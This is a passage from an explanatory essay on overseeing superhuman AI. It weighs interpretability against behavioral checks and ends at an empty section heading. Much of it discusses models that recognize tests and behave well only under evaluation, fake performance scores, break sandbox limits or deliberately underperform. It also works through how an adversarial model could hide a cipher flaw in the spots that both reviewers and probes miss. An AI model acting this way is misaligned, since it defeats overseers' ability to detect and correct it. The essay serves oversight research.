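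Some evidence suggests that models converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested whether images that a vision model represented similarly had captions that a language model also represented similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. The number of "Rosetta neurons" that independently trained networks share also rises with model size, as described earlier.

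The match between vision and language models was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues did not know how much of the gap was noise. Models may also agree because people chose similar data for them. Language models are especially likely to learn human concepts because they learn from human writing, so we can infer little from them about the concepts a model would develop after training mainly on its own results.

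Even if the hypothesis is true, a stronger model may find natural concepts that people haven't reached yet. Entropy was presumably just as natural a concept before Rudolf Clausius named it in 1865, but a physicist in 1800 would not have recognized it inside a machine. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to expect that people could learn a model's concepts than that they already have them.

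### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best test of whether people can learn such concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

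Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations *h*⁺ along a continuation it preferred with its activations *h*⁻ along a worse one. They then looked for a direction *v* that gave the preferred line the higher score at each step:

*v·h*⁺ > *v·h*⁻

Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers favored sparse ones, which use few of the numbers in the activations. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method doesn't require anyone to name the concept beforehand.

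A direction found this way might be meaningless, so Schut and colleagues used each direction to select example positions and trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on them. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions. A direction might also be something that every strong player already knows, so they compared AlphaZero's activations on human games with those on its own games, and kept the concepts that the activations from its own games captured better.

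The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions without help. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts. The four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%.

All four improved, which is impressive for players who had already spent most of their lives on the game. But the percentages are consistent with tests of only 12 positions for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player found just one more correct move, and the four together went from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24. All of them received the lessons, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style rather than from the concepts.

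In this study, a move counts as correct if AlphaZero would have made it, so the scores measure whether the grandmasters learned to agree with the model. This standard is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games. But an overseer has to recognize when the model is wrong, and the scores don't show that the grandmasters got better at that.

Chess is a favorable case for other reasons too. Every game has a clear result, so people can confirm that a strange idea works before learning it. Teachers can produce as many examples as they need, and students can practice an idea without putting it into words. The encryption company has no such test, because a cipher with a hidden weakness works normally until somebody breaks it. It also can't consult an independent expert, because the only expert on the new constructions is the model under suspicion.

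Another problem is the time needed to find and learn new concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the study, compares searching for them to looking for a needle in a haystack. If each concept takes experts hours to learn, they can study only the few that seem most important, and someone has to choose those before understanding them.

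### Turning activations into text

An easier option is to use an activation oracle, a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. A researcher might give it the activations from one line of the encryption proof and ask what the model was trying to hide. The method is very flexible, but researchers have to train the oracle on questions whose answers they can check. Like the reporter in the vault example, it may therefore learn to give the answers that people would find convincing.

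A natural language autoencoder avoids the need for labeled answers. It works like a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle. One model writes a description of the activations *h*, another model tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone, and training reduces the difference between the two:

‖*h* − *R*(description)‖²

where *R* is the model that does the rebuilding. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a worse reconstruction. However, training only rewards descriptions that the second model can use, so the two models could settle on meanings that an English reader would miss.

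A short description must also leave a lot out. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so 100 tokens carry at most 1,700 bits. One layer of Qwen3-32B passes on 5,120 numbers per token, or about 82,000 bits at two bytes each. Much of that is probably redundant or unimportant, but the writer still has to choose what to include, and is likely to leave out a concept that needs a page of explanation in favor of one that has a name.

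*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, warns that such methods can produce plausible statements with no basis in the activations. The paper introduces a simpler method, the Jacobian lens, which gives a ranked list of words instead of sentences. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. They then read any activation *h* from that layer with the formula

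lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Here norm rescales the result, *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, including words it may never say in the present conversation.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated middle step produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time.

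The lens can also show the results of unfamiliar processing in familiar words. When Sonnet 4.5 read the raw sequence of a protein, the lens showed words for the protein's biological function. Few people could have followed how the model reached this conclusion, but a biologist could check it.

### What happens outside the readable part

The lens can express part of an activation as a combination of a few words. This part, which the Anthropic paper calls the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The paper compares it to the "global workspace" of a theory in neuroscience, in which the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. The important question for oversight is how much of the model's thinking happens in the other 90% or more.

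The researchers tested this on 90 questions with an unspoken middle step. They built a representation of each middle step, such as "China", without using the lens, and split it into a readable part and a remainder. Swapping only the readable part changed the answer to match the new middle step 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder, even though the remainder was much larger. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the swap from affecting the readable part later on. So on these questions, the remainder mattered mainly because it affected the readable part.

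Other tasks hardly used the readable part. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model kept track of the length of each line well enough to break the next one in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked about the length.

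The researchers also removed the ten strongest readable directions at each token across a wide band of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed. The model can evidently do a lot of useful work outside the J-space. The paper suggests that a misaligned behavior could also run outside it if training had made the behavior automatic enough, and does not claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

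These experiments leave the question of alien concepts open because their middle steps were named things, such as spiders and countries. A researcher can't swap one nameless concept for another if she doesn't know that either exists. Most of the lens's directions stand for single tokens, so even "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept that would take a paragraph to explain may not appear in any recognizable form. At some positions, the researchers could make no sense of the top words and couldn't tell whether they were noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they had failed to recognize.

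But overseers may not need to understand the alien concept. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file to fake a better performance score, the lens showed the word "manipulation". A plan to hide a weakness in a cipher could use mathematics that no human knows and still involve the ordinary idea of hiding something. Looking for such familiar ideas is probably the best hope for interpretability beyond the peak of Olah's curve. It helps only with deliberate flaws, though, because a model that makes an honest mistake with its new constructions has no intent to deceive that overseers could detect.

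### Outputs that nobody understands

Behavioral oversight also runs into difficulty when people lack a concept. Suppose a time traveler advises a surgeon in 1800 to boil his instruments, and explains that this kills bacteria. The surgeon has no concept of bacteria, so he can't judge the explanation. He can still boil the instruments for half of his patients and compare how many die in each group. Judging by results works here because deaths are easy to count, happen within weeks, and mean the same thing to the surgeon and the time traveler.

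Behavioral oversight works less well when results are slow to appear, hard to observe or open to manipulation. In the vault example, the natural behavioral remedy is to install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all the cameras. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

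Training a model on human judgments directly creates an incentive to act as a human simulator, because it rewards answers that look right to the raters. An answer that uses a concept the raters don't have may score worse than a familiar but less accurate one, so training can favor explanations that the model's own reasoning didn't use.

Debate can handle some new concepts because the debaters can define them in terms of older ones. Suppose that each new term in the encryption proof is defined using two simpler terms, and that it takes 20 layers of definitions to reach terms a cryptographer knows. Writing out the definitions in full would take about a million familiar terms. In a debate, the opponent challenges one term at each layer, so the judge has to follow only 20 definitions. This is easier than reading the proof, provided that the opponent can find the right terms to challenge.

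The method is much less useful for a concept with no short definition. A chess grandmaster may sense that a position is dangerous but be unable to explain why in statements a beginner could check, and a superhuman model could have many such concepts. Two debaters who share one might both be right about a case and still be unable to show the judge that they are.

### Proofs that a computer checks

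Mathematics partly avoids this problem because a computer can check a proof that no person understands. Lean's checker is a small program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. It is just as reliable when the proof is millions of lines long and full of unfamiliar concepts, and when the author is a superhuman model rather than a student. Few other forms of oversight are so unaffected by the gap in capability between the AI and its overseers.

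This already matters for OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release, where fewer than half of the main results have a Lean version. A proof checker catches mistakes like the sign error behind the withdrawn manuscripts.

After a computer has checked a proof, people still have to understand the theorem. New concepts that appear only in the proof are harmless, but someone must carefully read the definitions of any that appear in the theorem's statement. A theorem that a cipher is "strongly secure" is useless if the model has defined "strongly secure" so that every cipher qualifies. Checking the statement is usually manageable for a famous problem, because mathematicians agreed on the wording long ago, but it is harder for a theorem about something the model invented.

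An engineer can state formally that a program sorts a list, but nobody knows how to do the same for most of what people want from AI systems, such as that a business plan is honest or that an agent will not try to gain power. A formal proof also covers only what the mathematical description includes. For example, a cipher can be proven secure while the computer running it reveals the key through small differences in how long each calculation takes.

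Even a Lean version of the encryption proof would not guarantee that the cipher is secure. Security proofs for practical ciphers usually show that breaking the cipher would be at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, and then assume that nobody can solve that problem efficiently. Cryptographers trust the familiar assumptions because experts have attacked them for decades without success. A model with new mathematics might choose a problem that looks hard to every cryptographer but that it can already solve. The proof would then pass every check even though the model could break the cipher.

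## What changes if the model works against its overseers

The greatest risk to the encryption company is a model that can break its own cipher and tries to hide this. An honest model's proof may also be too long or too strange to check, but its mistakes don't depend on whether it expects to be checked. An adversarial model can behave well whenever it expects a check, so the company's tests may be misleading.

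### Why outputs might not be enough

The main argument for interpretability starts from this problem. Imagine that the company has two models, one honest and one deceptive.

1. The deceptive model can work out what the honest one would write, and write the same thing.
2. If it does this whenever someone is checking, no judge can tell the two models apart by their outputs, however good the judge is.
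3. The models would still act differently in some other situation, so something inside them must differ.
4. Overseers should therefore look for that difference inside the models.

The first step gets easier as models become more capable. A weak model may fail to notice a test or may imitate honesty badly. A model that outperforms its overseers at nearly everything would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

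Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of the second step. Each hypothesis θ about a model's alignment determines how the model acts in every situation. It does so through a policy π(*a* | *h*, *z*), the probability that the model takes action *a* after a conversation *h*, given a clue *z* about whether this is a test. The theorem has three assumptions:

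- The evaluators see the model's behavior in only a finite set of conversations.
- The possible policies include some that depend on the clue *z*.
- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, lead to the same behavior in all the tested conversations and to different behavior elsewhere.

The proof is short. Both hypotheses give every tested conversation the same probability, so they also give the same probability to every possible set of test results *D*:

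P(*D* | θ) = P(*D* | θ′)

No rule for interpreting the results can then do better than guessing between the two hypotheses, and more tests of the same kind don't help. Santos-Grueiro adds that scalable oversight has the same limit when its judgments are based on behavior in a finite number of cases.

The theorem's conclusion, that the tests can't separate two models, follows almost directly from the third assumption, that the models behave the same in the tests and differently elsewhere. Much the same limit applies to anything that people test a finite number of times, such as a bridge. The theorem doesn't address how often training produces a model of this kind, which is what matters in practice. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signals an evaluation and less dependably when the prompt only implies one. This shows that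 such a model can exist, but this one was deliberately trained to behave that way.

The theorem also covers models that aren't deceptive. In the paper's toy example, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. Three agents behave the same way in the tests, but one avoids lava everywhere, another depends on the guardrails and fails without them, and a third takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails.

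A second result in the paper is more useful, because it limits how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of behavior between tests and real use, and *I* is how much information the model's clues give about which of the two it is in. Suppose that tests and real use are equally common, and that the model has only one clue, which is right 60% of the time. Then *I* is about 0.02 and *V* is at most about 20 percentage points. If the clue is right 51% of the time, *V* is at most about 2 points.

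Making tests more realistic therefore helps. If the model misbehaved whenever the 60% clue pointed to real use, it would also misbehave in 40% of the tests, and the evaluators would soon catch it. But a model that waits for a clue found in a few real cases and never in a test will pass every test, and one bad case may be enough for the company to lose everything the cipher protects.

### From a difference to a detection

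If two models would act differently on some input, their weights must differ, but overseers may not find the difference. The part of the network that causes the bad behavior may be inactive until the right clue appears, so the model's activations during a test could be the same as an honest model's. The theorem would then apply to interpretability too, because its proof requires only that the evidence be the same under both hypotheses, whether that evidence is outputs alone or outputs together with probe scores.

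Interpretability has a better chance of catching a model that recognizes a test and decides to behave well, because the recognition and the decision have to happen in the model's activations during the test. Overseers who can read the weights might also find an inactive mechanism, but they would have to understand parts of the network they have never seen active.

They would also need to know which differences matter. Two honest models trained from different random starting points differ in nearly all their weights. The company has no honest version of its model for comparison, and even if it had one, most of the differences between the two would be harmless.

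Samuel Marks and colleagues showed in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) that interpretability can sometimes distinguish between two things a model might have learned, even when its training data can't. They trained a classifier on short biographies in which gender and profession always went together, so it could have learned to identify either one. Without needing any biographies that broke this pattern, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, and judged 55 of them to be about gender. Switching off those 55 raised its accuracy at identifying professions on balanced data from 62% to 89%.

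This is what step four calls for, but under easy conditions. The language model had only 70 million weights, the classifier was not working to mislead the researchers, and anyone can recognize a feature for female pronouns. It would be much harder to tell a feature for "true" from one for "what an expert would believe", as in the vault example.

Suppose the company searches its model for deceptive mechanisms and finds none. How reassuring this is depends on how often the search would find one if one existed. Say the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is deceptive. If the search detects a deceptive mechanism half the time when there is one, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 5.3%. If it detects one 99% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.1%.

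Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, because researchers can measure the success rate only on models they have trained to deceive, which may not resemble the models that matter. A positive finding is easier to trust, because researchers can change the suspicious mechanism they found and see whether the model's behavior changes as they predicted.

One reply is that overseers could run only the part of the model they understand. If they can explain 99.9% of it, they could remove the rest, along with any hidden mechanism. At present this would reduce performance too much, as it did when OpenAI ran GPT-4 on reconstructed activations. The explained part might also be unsafe, because a reconstruction copies the exact strength of each feature, and those numbers can carry information that the features' labels don't describe.

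Monitors that read a model's internals can also be defeated, so a model's activations are not automatically more honest than its words.

### Models that recognize tests

To pass tests in this way, an adversarial model has to detect when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in 2025. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also tried training a model not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue its own goals. Evaluation awareness increased even though they filtered out the training examples that showed it, as one of them explains in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The speaker expects the same in any modern model trained with reinforcement learning.

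Anthropic met the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model's rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests was 0%, but it had recognized that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that described a real user, and took the difference:

*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(real user)

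They then subtracted this direction from the model's activations while it took the tests, a method called activation steering. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to stop treating the situations as tests and misbehaved more often. Interpretability supported behavioral oversight here, since the researchers still judged the model by what it did. Nanda points out that much more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models had contributed nothing to this result.

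The extra misbehavior suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had been behaving better because it recognized the tests. Or the subtraction may have disturbed something else, which researchers can check by subtracting random directions of the same size and seeing whether the model misbehaves as much. When Anthropic steered a later Claude model in a similar way, the model mentioned tests less often, but its rate of misbehavior hardly changed. That model may have behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, or the steering may have removed its remarks about tests without removing the suspicion.

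Anthropic chose not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model had often said it recognized the tests. Anthropic expected that it had also recognized many others without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent its real behavior.

Later reports on Claude models try to measure this silent recognition from the activations. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts, as *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes. The same summary gives a breakdown by turn, meaning each of the model's contributions to a conversation:

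| Evidence of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

In about six out of seven turns with clear evidence that the model suspected a test, only the activations showed it. This is a good argument for interpretability, because someone reading only the text would have missed most of the cases. But the model wrote that it suspected a test in 1.1% of turns, and although these cases were the easiest to confirm, the activations gave no clear sign of suspicion in nearly three quarters of them.

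Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports internal measurements, for which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

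As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, or in which direction. Without one, good results are hard to interpret. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop may mean that the model behaves better or that it has become better at recognizing this kind of test.

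Results from the other models give some reason to believe the improvement is real. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, but Opus 5.5 broke the sandbox's limits in 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Differences in awareness therefore probably don't explain most of the fall. This evidence is indirect because the awareness scores come from audit transcripts, not the sandbox tests.

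Other companies report the same trend. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that awareness is much higher in Google's Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier Gemini models, but that its effect on the results is unclear.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models also voiced suspicion that they were being tested far more often in the test than in real use, where the rate was between 4.6% and 23.5%.

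The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and these results don't show that any of the models was deceptive. But they do mean that developers can't correct a test score by simply assuming that real behavior is worse.

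OpenAI also says that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even a simulation built from real conversations can contain small inconsistencies in its simulated tool replies. Developers who rely on realism therefore have to keep improving their tests as models improve, and they may not notice when they have fallen behind.

### Combining the two kinds of check

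Since either approach can miss a deceptive model, the company might use both. If each of two checks misses a share *q* of the hidden flaws, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

Suppose reviewers who read the model's proofs miss 10% of hidden flaws, and a probe on its activations also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and 1% of the flaws get past both checks. If ρ is 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

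| Correlation between misses | Flaws missed by both | Chance that the probe misses a flaw that the reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91% |

A correlation of about 0.5 is easy to reach, because it arises if roughly half of each check's misses have a cause that also defeats the other check. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of flaws that get past both checks.

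The same arithmetic shows why an unreliable probe can be worth having. Suppose the company can add either a second team of reviewers or a probe. The second team also misses 10% of flaws, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first team's. The probe misses 40% of flaws, independently of the reviewers. Adding the second team lets 5.5% of flaws through, while adding the probe lets only 4% through. Interpretability may therefore be valuable because it fails for different reasons than behavioral oversight does, even if it fails more often.

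An adversarial model makes this kind of independence harder to get because it can choose where to put a flaw. Suppose a proof has 100 places where a flaw could go. The reviewers would miss a flaw in 10 of them, and the probe would miss a flaw in 10, with one place in common. An honest mistake in a random place gets past both checks 1% of the time. If the model knows which places the reviewers miss and picks one of those at random, the flaw gets past both 10% of the time. If it also knows where the probe fails, it can pick the shared place and get past both every time.

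The model's knowledge of the checks thus becomes a shared cause of failure. A model that knows a lot about them gets past both, while one that knows little tends to be caught by at least one, so both checks fail together more often than they would for honest mistakes. Evaluation awareness has a similar effect. If the model recognizes a test and doesn't try to hide a flaw, its proof looks sound and its activations may look harmless too.

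The company can measure the correlation only on flaws it knows about, such as ones its staff planted. Those flaws aren't selected to exploit the weak spots of both checks, so the measured correlation will probably be too low. Redwood Research similarly concludes that if models often know they are being audited and can hide their misalignment when they do, developers should not expect an audit to catch a misaligned model.

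Redwood suggests measuring the abilities a model would need to work against its overseers, such as noticing tests and carrying out tasks covertly, and then trusting a clean audit only as far as those measurements justify. Anthropic already makes some use of such measurements. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, which weakens some of the claims in Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment is low. Anthropic considers the remaining evidence sufficient. An obvious weakness of this approach is that a deceptive model could deliberately perform badly on the measurements.

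### The search for worst-case guarantees

All these calculations depend on the average rate at which checks fail, but an adversarial model looks for the cases where they fail. Some researchers therefore want a worst-case guarantee, meaning a limit that holds for every input in a stated set, including any that a deceptive model might wait for.

Guaranteeing that a model will never approve a dangerous action wouldn't require a complete explanation of the model. Suppose the model approves the action only when some internal score is above 0. Researchers understand part of the computation, and that part gives a score of at most −5 on every allowed input. If they can prove that the rest of the network never changes the score by more than 2, the total can't exceed −3, and the model will never approve the action. If they know only that the rest of the network changes the score by 0.1 on average,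 they can't rule out an input on which it raises the score by 6, which could lead the model to approve the action.

Proofs like this are extremely hard to find for large networks. The Alignment Research Center, which also worked on the vault problem, has looked for a less strict alternative. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, proposes estimating a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal conditions both hold, and each holds for one input in 100,000. The first estimate is one in 10 billion. If a researcher then finds that the same phrase in the input triggers both conditions, the estimate rises to as much as one in 100,000.

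The estimate would come from an explanation of how the model works, so it could cover events too rare to appear in tests. Even after three million random tests without a failure, a model that answers a billion requests could still fail nearly 1,000 times. But the estimate is not a proof, and it will be too low if nobody has noticed an important connection.

The center also hopes to use such explanations to detect anomalies. In the vault example, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If researchers had a good explanation of why the system predicts that picture in ordinary cases, they could raise an alarm whenever it predicted the same picture for a different reason.

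So far, published tests of these ideas have used small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often transformers with at most four layers would produce a particular word, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some of their methods searched for inputs that made the word more likely, and others extrapolated from the pattern of activations on ordinary inputs. Both kinds beat random testing, but the searches worked better. This is somewhat disappointing for the center's program, because extrapolation was supposed to help when a dangerous input is so hard to find that a search may fail.

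In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) instead propose borrowing renormalization, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail. At each step, physicists average over the finest details, adjust the description so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements, and see which quantities still matter.

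Applied to a neural network, this might turn thousands of narrow features into fewer, broader ones. That would reverse feature splitting, in which one feature for "scientist" becomes separate features for Einstein, Turing and others. Greenspan and colleagues want a principled way to choose the level of detail and a limit on how much the discarded details can affect the result. If they succeeded, researchers could draw conclusions about a model without first labeling everything in it.

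Their paper is a research agenda that leaves basic choices open, such as which scale to use. In a physical system, distance or energy usually provides a natural scale. A language model has several candidates, including the length of the text and the strength of different patterns in its activations, and the right scale may be a combination of these. The paper also aims for guarantees "or at least diagnostics" of when researchers can safely ignore the details, but a diagnostic that is usually right would not be a worst-case guarantee.

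Deception is also a difficult case for any method that discards details. The motions of individual molecules in a gas mostly average out, but a mechanism in a trained network that has no effect on ordinary inputs might determine the output on one rare input. To protect the encryption company, a scale-aware method would have to keep every such mechanism or prove that there are none.

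## Time, and handing the work to AI systems

A check that could catch a deceptive model is useful only if it is ready before the model is. Interpretability and behavioral oversight probably need different amounts of further research, so which one people rely on could depend on when superhuman systems arrive. AI systems now do some of this research themselves, which makes the dates harder to predict because they may speed up one approach more than the other.

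### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI development as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thinks that nobody can stop the technology but that people can influence the order in which its parts arrive. He wants interpretability to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

His long-term goal is a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would use it the way doctors use MRI, scanning the model, treating the problem through training, and scanning again. As with monitors of a model's written reasoning, the problems left after repeated retraining would tend to be the ones the scan misses.

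Amodei cited an exercise at Anthropic as a sign of progress. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching the brain-scan stage within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they came that early, the brain scan would arrive three to nine years after them. Anthropic's own target was less demanding. It wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

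A tool that finds 60% of problems would arguably meet this target, though it would fall far short of the 99.9% reliability that Nanda has suggested. Researchers can also only test such a tool on flaws they already know about.

By late 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability routinely, but it had not shown that its tools detect most problems. In an October update to its public list of safety goals, Anthropic said that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment, and that all its recent system cards include evidence from it. *Previous goals* records the more specific aim Anthropic had set for October 1, which was to use interpretability in a way that gives "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Although this is much less demanding than detecting most problems, the company had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the goal,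 compared with high confidence in the rest. It also warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

The October update does not say directly whether interpretability met this standard. The results on evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview suggest that it did, since the activations often showed a suspicion of being tested that the text did not. But Anthropic said it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended, and such tests are the closest anyone can get to measuring how many problems the tools catch. It then retired the whole goal while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective. Amodei's target may still have until the end of 2027, depending on how one reads "by 2027", but the public evidence is far from showing that it has been met.

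Models have meanwhile kept improving. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its work on reducing risk to keep the risk low.

Forecasts of when AI will reach the level that worries people vary widely. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The two forecasts cover different milestones, since AI could automate research long before it can do everything. The survey also predates nearly all the models discussed here, and an AI company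 may be inclined to expect fast progress.

If superhuman systems arrive within two or three years, behavioral oversight and probes have the advantage, because developers already use both and could improve them in that time. A full map of a model or a worst-case guarantee would probably come too late. If the systems are twenty years away, the brain scan would be ready even if it took twice as long as Amodei estimates. Extra time may do less for behavioral oversight, because more research doesn't help judges tell apart two models whose outputs are the same.

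### What a speedup does to the order

AI labor could change these conclusions, but only if it speeds up some kinds of research more than others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that interpretability needs six more years at today's pace to become reliable enough, oversight needs three, and superhuman systems are four years away. Oversight would then be ready a year early and interpretability two years late.

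| Speedup from AI labor | Oversight ready | Interpretability ready | Superhuman systems arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Everything three times as fast | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year 4 months |
| Interpretability six times as fast, the rest three times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year 4 months |

If everything speeds up threefold, the order stays the same and interpretability is still late. If interpretability speeds up sixfold and everything else threefold, interpretability is ready at the same time as oversight and four months before the superhuman systems. In this example, interpretability research has to speed up 1.5 times as much as capabilities research to be ready in time, and twice as much as oversight research to be ready when oversight is.

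A general speedup also leaves less room for delays, since it cuts oversight's lead over the superhuman systems from twelve months to four. Suppose six months of the oversight work can't go any faster, because people have to read the results and decide whether to trust them. The other two and a half years take ten months at triple speed, so oversight is ready after 16 months, when the superhuman systems arrive. If interpretability also needs six months of human work, it takes 17 months even if the rest goes six times as fast, which is a month too late.

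It is hard to say which approach AI labor would help more. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods. Much interpretability research can be checked by experiment. An AI system can test a neuron's label by using it to predict when the neuron will fire, and test a proposed mechanism by switching it off. The work also divides into millions of similar small tasks. Some research on debate needs hundreds of human judges, and AI labor doesn't speed up their reading.

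There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Carlsmith points out that AI companies need scalable oversight to build better products, because they can't automate a task well if they can't tell whether the AI did it well. Oversight research should therefore attract money that interpretability research won't. Interpretability scores can also mislead an automated researcher. For example, sparse autoencoders get respectable scores even on untrained networks. Capabilities research may speed up more than either approach, because it has the clearest measures of success.

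### Automated researchers at work

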